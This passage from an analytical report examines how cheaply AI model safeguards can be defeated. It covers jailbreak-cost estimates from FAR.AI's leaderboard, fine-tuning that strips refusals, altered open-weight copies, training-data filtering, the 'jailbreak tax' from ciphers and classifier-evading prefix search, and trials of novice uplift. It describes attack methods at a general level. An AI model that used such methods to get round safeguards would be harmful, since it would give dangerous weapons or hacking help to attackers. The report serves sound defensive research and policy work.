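FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses effort in dollars, and its method is easier to inspect because the technical report gives the formula. The search starts from 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are ways of framing a harmful request. The rest strengthen the framing, disguise the text or follow up on the model's first answer. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

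The 360 harmful requests, which the leaderboard calls attacker goals, cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and two outside experts reviewed each of them. The other half are less technical but state a harmful purpose. Without a jailbreak, the models refused all of these. Once jailbroken, they answered them almost as readily as the technical requests, according to Gleave.

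Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested the combinations in three stages. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that domain. For each request, three automated judges had to agree that the answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list.

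The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's headline costs, $58 and $278, are the average spending per jailbreak found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The average is a flawed measure of attack effort because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and because it counts slight variations on the same idea as separate discoveries.

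FAR.AI therefore also calculated what a careful attacker would expect to spend before finding one. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker in this calculation first tests each combination on eight requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. Survivors are tested on 95 more, for a total of 103 queries, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 75% of the time and one that works 85%. As an invented example, if a query costs 2 cents and one combination in ten survives the short test, the average combination takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries, or 35 cents. If one combination in 50 is universal, the search costs $17.50. If the working jailbreaks overlap so much that they represent half as many distinct ideas, the estimate doubles to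 $35.

For the real models, the calculation gives these costs:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

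The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on the formula. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, which appears to be a simple average, while the fuller calculation gives $206. An attacker who skipped the short test and ran the long one on every combination would pay $954.

FAR.AI's claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" also compares a simple average of $58 with a lower limit from the fuller calculation. When both figures come from the fuller calculation, the gap in Grok's median domain is at least 87-fold, or at least 15-fold for the attacker who skips the short test. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking deserves more confidence than any of the dollar amounts.

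These discovery costs exclude the attacker's time and the cost of building FAR.AI's software. Reusing a known jailbreak can be far cheaper than finding a new one. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for the previous version worked unchanged. Low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

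### Why finding nothing gives only a bound

The formula can't be used if a search finds no universal jailbreaks, because that would mean dividing by zero. FAR.AI instead uses an upper limit on the success rate, given by the rule of three. If none of n random trials succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, the limit is 0.3%, so an attacker searching at random would have to try at least 333 combinations on average, which FAR.AI converts into a cost of at least $14,200.

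In a space of 100 million combinations, a success rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 jailbreaks. Finding none in 1,000 random draws is therefore consistent with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol having either no jailbreaks in that space or many thousands.

The $14,200 figure depends on how hard FAR.AI searched as well as how strong the safeguards are. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, this lower limit would have roughly doubled with no change to the models. The figure is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Claude Fable 5, so it can't show which is better defended there. It is also a limit on the average cost, and in a random search about one attacker in ten succeeds by the time they have spent a tenth of the average.

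Above all, the limit applies only to this search method. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, and Gleave describes the test as a minimum standard for any deployed model. A different method might find a jailbreak for less than $14,200, or find one where FAR.AI's toolkit never would.

UK AISI, using other methods, had already found universal jailbreaks that let GPT-5.6 develop software exploits on its own, as Callahan reports in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6* (2026). The security company Penligent lists universal cyber jailbreaks among the findings that OpenAI confirmed on 9 July in its system card, the safety document for the release. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following week and found no universal jailbreaks in any domain, including cyber. OpenAI may have blocked the earlier jailbreaks by then, since it says it reproduces and fixes those that testers report. But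 a skilled team had succeeded against the same family of models shortly before, so FAR.AI's result is weak evidence that such a team would fail.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, the search would have cost about $1 million. This measures the defender's effort, and an attacker who gets lucky or has a better idea could spend far less. Still, it suggests that a $14,200 search can cover only a small share of possible attacks.

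Results also go out of date. On 6 August, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding tool, Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026). FAR.AI's July result may not apply to the version most ChatGPT subscribers have used since.

### What expertise added

The tester who chose the other 500 combinations did much better than chance on the two weaker models. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of the 500 (46%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random combinations. On Grok 4.5, 77% were, compared with 6% of the random ones. The chosen combinations were also more likely to work in several domains.

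The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random attack, but more efficiently. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, the two attacks' success rates were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mainly used a few techniques that work and left out those that add nothing or get in the way. A defender could therefore use a low-effort random search to find where a model is weak, but relying on its success rate would lead them to badly underestimate how easily an expert can exploit those weaknesses.

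Only one person chose these combinations, so another expert's advantage might be quite different in size. FAR.AI also had the tester spread the choices evenly over all 23 framings and didn't tune them to any particular model. An attacker would face neither restriction and could probably do better.

### How judging errors affect the leaderboard

FAR.AI checked its automated judges against human ratings of 600 answers. The judges counted 2% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 24% of successful ones. FAR.AI concludes that it may have undercounted jailbreaks, but that the errors don't affect the comparison between models.

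The missed successes could matter more for the comparison between domains. In biology, the judges missed a third of the successful answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The rate must vary between jailbreaks, because ten expert-chosen combinations did pass the biological test on Grok 4.3, the previous version. The estimate is also based on only 60 successful answers. Still, judging errors may account for some of the apparent strength of Grok and Gemini in biology.

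They are unlikely to account for all of it. UK AISI, using a different method, also found biology better defended than other domains, and Gleave says that developers worked on it first. The change between Grok versions fits this explanation. The ten biological jailbreaks had disappeared by Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test.

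FAR.AI also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Its judges looked for specific and relevant detail, which a model can make up. The dollar figures are therefore the cost of getting a detailed answer, which may not be correct enough to help someone cause harm.

### What the measures leave out

The five Common Criteria factors are a useful check on what each figure covers:

| Factor | Attack success rate | UK AISI's expert hours | FAR.AI's dollar cost |
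|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Only as a number of attempts | Measured | Left out |
| Expertise | Left out | Always expert | Built into the toolkit |
| Knowledge of the target | Left out | Not measured separately | Mostly public techniques |
| Window of opportunity | Left out | Not measured separately | Assumes no limit on queries |
| Equipment | Left out | Not measured separately | Price of queries only |

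*Risk Under Pressure* counts computing operations. That count would fill part of the last row, but it too leaves out the skill behind an attack.

Opportunity is probably the most important gap for hosted models. The first stage of FAR.AI's search alone sent 60,000 prompts to each model, nearly all of them attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. A real attacker who did this from one account would risk losing it, and the $14,200 doesn't include the cost of replacing accounts.

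The omission matters less for the weakest models. About one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, so an attacker with the toolkit would need around 640 prompts to screen enough combinations across all five domains, plus some more to confirm the result. To stop that search, account checks would have to react within the first few hundred suspicious requests. An attacker who copies a working jailbreak might send only one suspicious request.

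## What changes when an attacker can retrain the model?

An attacker who can retrain a model may no longer need a jailbreak, because fine-tuning can weaken or remove the model's trained refusals. The altered model will then answer harmful requests that are stated plainly. A provider can still monitor and shut down an altered model on its own servers, but not a downloaded copy.

### Why a little training can undo refusal

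A language model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. It makes the model much more likely to refuse certain requests, but *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* explains that the unsafe knowledge stays in the weights. Further training can therefore bring back the answers without teaching the model anything new about weapons or hacking.

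Researchers have tried to make refusal harder to train away, with little success so far. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published in August 2025, estimates that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to undo existing methods.

### The 2023 experiments

In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's paid service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), training on ten openly harmful examples made both models respond to most harmful requests. OpenAI charged less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo.

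The altered models also complied with kinds of request that the ten examples did not cover, including those for malware. Ten examples on other subjects could hardly have taught a model to write malware, so it must have had that ability already. The researchers concluded that the training had broadly removed the guardrails without adding new behaviour.

The $0.20 price covers only the training run, not the time and skill needed to choose the examples, though ten examples can't take very long to choose. Both the price and the model are old, and OpenAI scheduled the model for shutdown in October 2026.

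The same researchers found that people can weaken safeguards by accident. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on popular, harmless datasets for improving general abilities, the models complied with more harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than with harmful examples. If refusal is a fairly shallow tendency, training for an unrelated purpose could plausibly disturb it.

Accidental damage to safeguards matters in a threat model because it makes other attacks easier. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records and puts the result on its website. A visitor who tries a few known jailbreaks may succeed, even though the same prompts would fail on the original model. The model's developer wouldn't discover this by testing the original, and the company may not think to test at all.

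### Fine-tuning services in 2026

OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out a timetable for closing the kind of service that the researchers used. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform have been unable to start. On 2 July, OpenAI also cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to fine-tune models from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

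OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timetable, so the closure does not show that OpenAI considered the service too dangerous. An attacker can no longer open an account there and start training.

Other companies still sell fine-tuning. In April 2026, Microsoft began letting customers fine-tune OpenAI's o4-mini from more than a dozen of its data-centre regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026).

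Providers check both the training data and the finished model. Microsoft scans each customer's training data and stops the fine-tuning job if it detects harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the fine-tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes similar checks on all its fine-tuned models.

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) showed that attackers can defeat the screening of training data. Testing the retrained model should work better because it examines the effects of the training, but a test can only catch failures on the kinds of request it includes.

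Screening also causes problems for honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complain that the company rejected training files they considered clean without explaining what triggered the block. One objects that OpenAI could accept a dataset and then block the same data a month later.

### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

A provider that sells fine-tuning keeps the altered model on its own servers, so the attacker has removed only one layer of protection. A developer that releases the weights loses the other layers as well:

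| | Model altered on a provider's service | Model altered after download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Weakened or gone | Weakened or gone |
| Classifiers and account checks | Provider can still apply them | User can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Provider can see requests and answers | Nobody but the user sees them |
| Fixing a weakness | Provider can update the model | Old copies keep working |
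| Withdrawing the model | Provider can switch it off | Impossible once others have copies |
| Passing it on | Only through the customer's account or product | Anyone can post a copy online |

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. No developer seems to have solved this problem. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and tampered with the safeguards of every one. The team built a standard set of attacks for these tests so that others can compare defences on equal terms.

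### Altered copies that others can download

People have already posted many altered copies of models online. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) studied 8,608 model repositories and tested 20 representative altered copies. These complied with unsafe requests far more often than unaltered models, which complied with 19.2% on average. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that such copies have almost no guardrails left on questions about terrorism.

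The number of altered copies has grown quickly. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, counts more than 5,000 models altered with one popular technique so that they no longer refuse, up from zero in 2023. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* had reported in May 2026 that the hosting site Hugging Face alone had more than 6,000 altered models, up from about 600 in 2024.

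The two figures don't match, perhaps because the counts used different rules or because people had taken some copies down. The zero also exaggerates the change a little, because it covers only one technique, and the 2023 experiments show that people could already remove refusals from an open-weight model by other means. A count of copies also doesn't measure danger, since many may be variants of the same few models, and most could be too weak to help with anything serious.

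Making an altered copy has also become easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading AI laboratory, but that a person with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. His claim probably applies only to small models, because the most capable open-weight models need much more expensive hardware. An attacker without that hardware can still rent it or use a copy that somebody else hosts.

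Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a startup that took GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and launched a version without many of the usual safeguards the month after the original came out.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

How much danger an altered copy adds depends on what the model can do. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July.

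*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied on two tests. The first measured how far the model got towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. But it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

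The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models.

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way into the network. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a way to complete the attack.

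Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so an attacker who wanted to use it for hacking would have gained little by retraining it, at least for the kinds of task in the assessment.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. For defenders who want to know what is technically possible, the closed models were clearly ahead. An attacker would compare Kimi K3 with the public versions, and its disadvantage there was smaller. For an attacker who couldn't get past the closed models' safeguards, Kimi K3 may even have been ahead.

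*How Far Behind the Frontier*, by UK AISI, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. It describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the stronger closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses. The estimate was based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched closed models from late 2025 and early 2026. UK AISI warned that it could not predict when open-weight models would match the much larger advances that closed models made in April 2026.

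Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with either Claude model.

### The case for releasing weights anyway

Open-weight models have benefits that a hosted service can't easily match. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. Users can adapt the model to their work, pay only for computing and rely on it to stay the same. Nobody can take away a downloaded model, whereas under OpenAI's timetable, customers who built products on its fine-tuning service must now find another way to make new versions.

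Researchers also need access to weights to study a model's internal workings, and UK AISI says that some of its safety research depends on open models. Outsiders can test open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones, and open models keep a few companies from dominating the market. Sirisha Rambhatla, a professor at Waterloo, worked on the tampering study. Her team broke all 21 models, but she told the university that open-weight models "remain essential to AI research and accountability".

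Models without refusals also have legitimate uses. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE says police may use an altered model to simulate a possible terrorist attack. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals made a more political argument to NPR, saying that a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would make their power permanent.

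These arguments are strong for most models, since an altered copy of a weak model gives a criminal little that a search engine doesn't. They are weaker for a model that could seriously help someone build a weapon, because a developer who misjudges the model can't undo its release. The political argument is also weaker if a capability helps attackers much more than defenders, because spreading it widely may not protect ordinary people from the powerful.

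It therefore seems better to judge each model by what it can do than to favour or oppose open weights in general. In 2024, Stanford HAI similarly advised policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed, because it argued that fine-tuning services had brought the risks of closed models close to those of open ones. That argument is weaker now that a major provider is closing its fine-tuning service.

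### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Restricting access to fine-tuning protects hosted models but not downloaded ones, which would need a safeguard that survives retraining. The most promising candidate is filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) describes a trial at Anthropic. Researchers used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models kept their useful abilities, while their scores on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing. In a hypothetical case where guessing gives 25% and an ordinary model scores 40%, a model trained on filtered data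 would score about 35%, still well above guessing.

In another trial the same month, UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and Oxford researchers tested whether the effects of filtering training data last through retraining. They trained language models without material on biological threats. The University of Oxford (2025) reported that a filtered model resisted further training on up to 25,000 papers about such threats, or more than 300 million tokens. This made filtering over ten times as effective as the best earlier methods.

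The barrier looks much lower when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of that length would now cost about $50 in rented computing. That is at least 250 times the price of the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but still trivial for the novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model, who has up to $30,000. The attacker would also need a suitable collection of documents and enough skill to run the training, which may be harder to get than the money.

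In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, published the most detailed test of durability so far. They studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and some already exclude virus data from training for fear that the models could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

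The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others without viral proteins. They compared how well each model predicted missing parts of a protein, the effects of mutations and which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering made the larger models worse at all three tasks for viral proteins and did little harm for other proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

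Filtering affected some virus families much more than others, which the average doesn't show. Among the families with enough data to measure, one accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's lost ability to predict missing parts. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model had become worse at predicting mutations. Filtering reduced performance most where the unfiltered model had performed well.

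The team then trained the filtered models on the missing viral data, which restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end GPU and cost $47 to $79 in computing. The retrained model became slightly worse on other proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker.

Recovery cost more for larger models. By the same conversion, it cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters and about $14 for one with 650 million. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, recovery would cost about $5,000 to $8,000 for a model 100 times as large as the biggest one tested. That is a guess from very few data points, and the cost rose faster than size between the first two models. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

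The study has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design, which was comparatively weak on viruses even without filtering. They measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Their cost estimates leave out the work of finding the data, which is easy for proteins because most sequences are public. They did not look for cheaper ways to restore the lost ability, but they suspect some exist.

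The models needed data on a particular family of viruses to become good at predicting its proteins, and data on other families was not enough. Controlling access to the most dangerous data might therefore work better than filtering alone, at least for data that is not yet public.

The skill barrier may not last, however. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that AI agents can now do much of the programming needed to fine-tune a biological model and recover filtered abilities. GovAI advises developers of such models not to rely on filtering alone.

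All these trials dealt with weapons or biology, so they provide little support for filtering training data as a defence against hacking. Developers can remove papers on dangerous pathogens without making a model much worse at writing emails, but removing everything that helps someone exploit software would probably make it worse at writing and repairing software, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

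### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

No safeguard reliably survives retraining, so developers can assess before release how much harm a model could do without safeguards. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, UK AISI recommends giving auditors full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it for harmful purposes. It ranks these audits and training data filtering among the most important measures for open-weight models.

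An audit before release helps the developer decide whether to publish the weights, but it doesn't make the model any safer. A test of refusals would be close to useless for this purpose, because attackers can remove the refusals for a few dollars or download a copy with them already removed.

The timing of the Kimi K3 assessment shows how staged release can allow time for such tests. Moonshot first offered the model as a hosted service, and UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. That left very little time to act on a worrying result. The testers had also run only a small selection of tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

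Even a thorough audit can underestimate the danger, because people will go on finding better ways to use a model for years after its release. A later tool or training method may give it abilities that the auditors never saw. A developer that releases the weights of a borderline model is relying on this not happening. If it does happen, the developer can slow the spread by withdrawing the download, but other sites may still have copies. The maker of the refusal-removal tool told NPR that he is already working to keep it available in case hosting sites take altered models down.

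## Do cheap attacks lead to real harm?

Former members of Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria, say that their commanders learned to get round chatbots' safeguards and used the answers to make stronger bombs. If they are right, cheap attacks have already contributed to real harm, but nobody has measured how much. In a large laboratory trial, novices who could use AI models were no more likely than others to finish a difficult biological procedure.

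An answer from a model leads to harm only if it is correct, the person who gets it can act on it, and it adds to what they could have found elsewhere. Most jailbreak research tests only whether the model answers, though a smaller body of work also examines whether the answer could lead to harm.

### How much a jailbreak degrades the answers

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. If an attacker disguises a request in a cipher, for example, the model has to decode it, work out the answer and often encode the reply, and it may make mistakes at each step. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. A high jailbreak tax would help defenders, because an attacker who got past the safeguards would often receive bad advice.

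*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Anthropic, May 2026) measured the tax on five Claude models as the difference in accuracy with and without a jailbreak. Each model answered five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly on biology. The 28 jailbreaks came from expert testers, published research and people who had reported them for a reward. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role play, planted instructions and computer-generated strings.

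Averaged over all the jailbreaks and tests, accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model. It fell by 7.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, when that model could think for as long as its settings allowed. These drops were about 33% of Haiku's normal score and about 8% of Opus's.

Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get better answers by jailbreaking a leading model than by using a weaker one that never refuses. This means defenders can expect less protection from the capability gap between the best closed models and the altered copies of open-weight models that people share online.

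The tax is lower for more capable models partly because they are better at decoding. The researchers read the models' answers to one set of questions and found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Most jailbreaks without ciphers only slightly reduced the performance of models more capable than Haiku.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need reasoning than on those that need only recall. The researchers ranked the five tests by how much the models' scores improved when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning added 25 points on the most demanding test, where jailbreaks cut accuracy by an average of 21.8%, and one point on the least demanding, where they cut it by 12.0%. The researchers suggest that a complicated jailbreak competes for the capacity a model needs to reason, and that small errors then build up over many steps. They did not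 test this explanation, and five tests are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

If errors build up, jailbreaks should reduce performance most on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers applied some of the jailbreaks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals while it worked as an agent on a multi-step task. Its performance fell by 40% on average. A jailbreak might therefore reduce performance much more on a long hacking attempt than on a factual question about biology, though one preliminary experiment is weak evidence for this.

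The average tax also hides a trade-off. A jailbreak that leaves answers intact is of no use if a safety classifier blocks it, so the researchers sent 25 harmful biology requests to the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers:

| Type of jailbreak | Requests that got past the classifier | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search using only queries | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Instructions aimed at the classifier | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
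| Complicated ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Close to none | Varied widely |

An attacker using a complicated cipher could often get past the classifier, but the model lost about a third of its ability. The automated search avoided this loss, and the answers did not get worse as its output became better at evading the classifier. The search probably works so well because it adds text before a question without changing the question.

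The search takes skill and computing power, so most attackers could not run it themselves. But one run produced 135 usable pieces of text, and anybody who obtained one while it still worked would also get the high-quality answers. The tax is therefore another obstacle mainly for people who can neither run such a search nor get its results.

Strings from the 2023 gradient-based method also had almost no effect on the quality of answers, even for the weakest model, so poor answer quality does not limit gradient-based attacks.

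The study may slightly understate how much model performance a real attacker would lose by using a jailbreak. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best result. They could identify the best one because they had the correct answers, which an attacker usually lacks. The study also covers only one company's models, and a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without being able to write reliable instructions. Still, the researchers seem right to advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a leading model much less useful.

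*Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the BBC used jailbreaks to get complete instructions for explosives from both chatbots, and that licensed experts proved the instructions worked. FAR.AI's leaderboard did not establish whether jailbroken models' answers are correct, but the BBC's test suggests that at least some are. The test does not show that someone without the experts' training could have followed the instructions.

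### Whether correct answers make a novice more capable

Two trials with models from 2025, one at a computer and the other in a laboratory, tested how much AI helps novices in biology and got very different results.

In the computer trial, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under one condition throughout.

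On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The models often did better alone than with a novice. Apparently the novices didn't know how to get the best answers from the models, or didn't recognise good ones.

Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes, despite the models' safeguards. But some had experience testing models or writing prompts, so they may have found this easier than a typical novice would. The participants also used models from the first half of 2025, and several developers have strengthened their safeguards since.

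The laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest had only the internet. The only training they received was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI models.

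The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

But the trial also can't rule out a large effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. By my calculation, if models doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would fail to detect the effect more than half the time.

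Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More people in that group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have given no benefit. They ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had chosen in advance.

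The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made errors in a task that required detailed work with DNA sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. By the end, participants with models thought the models were less valuable than they had in the second week, while those without models had become more convinced that they were missing out.

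The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, so no participant had to get past one. The trial therefore provides little evidence about jailbreaks themselves, but it gives a rough idea of what a novice in mid-2025 would have gained from a jailbreak that didn't affect the quality of the answers. A novice using a complicated jailbreak would probably have gained somewhat less.

The results of the two trials are compatible if knowledge was only part of what the novices lacked. A language model can answer written questions correctly, but the laboratory participants also needed to handle equipment, keep cells alive and notice when something had gone wrong. A threat model for biological weapons should therefore not treat a high score on a written test as proof that a novice could make such a weapon.

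We can't be very confident that either result still holds. The strongest models today are far more capable than those of mid-2025 and would probably make fewer of the errors that held participants back. People have also had more practice using them. But no model can do the manual work for a person in an ordinary laboratory.

The laboratory trial is an even poorer guide to hacking, which has no manual stage. A model can carry out many of the steps itself, as Kimi K3 did when it completed a simulated attack on a company network. The user may need to learn very little, so a trial of how much novices learn could miss most of the uplift. The jailbreak tax on long tasks would matter more.

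Criminals can also use AI for hacking without asking it for technical advice. Fortune (2025) reports that hackers use synthetic audio and video to impersonate business or government leaders and get into sensitive networks. A safeguard against harmful instructions would do little to prevent this, because the harm comes from how someone uses an otherwise ordinary recording.

### How Boko Haram learned to use chatbots

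Trials and tests involve volunteers, so they provide no evidence about who misuses models in practice. The most detailed evidence comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who published a study of Boko Haram's use of AI in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of the group's two main factions, one of which is part of the Islamic State (ISIS) network.

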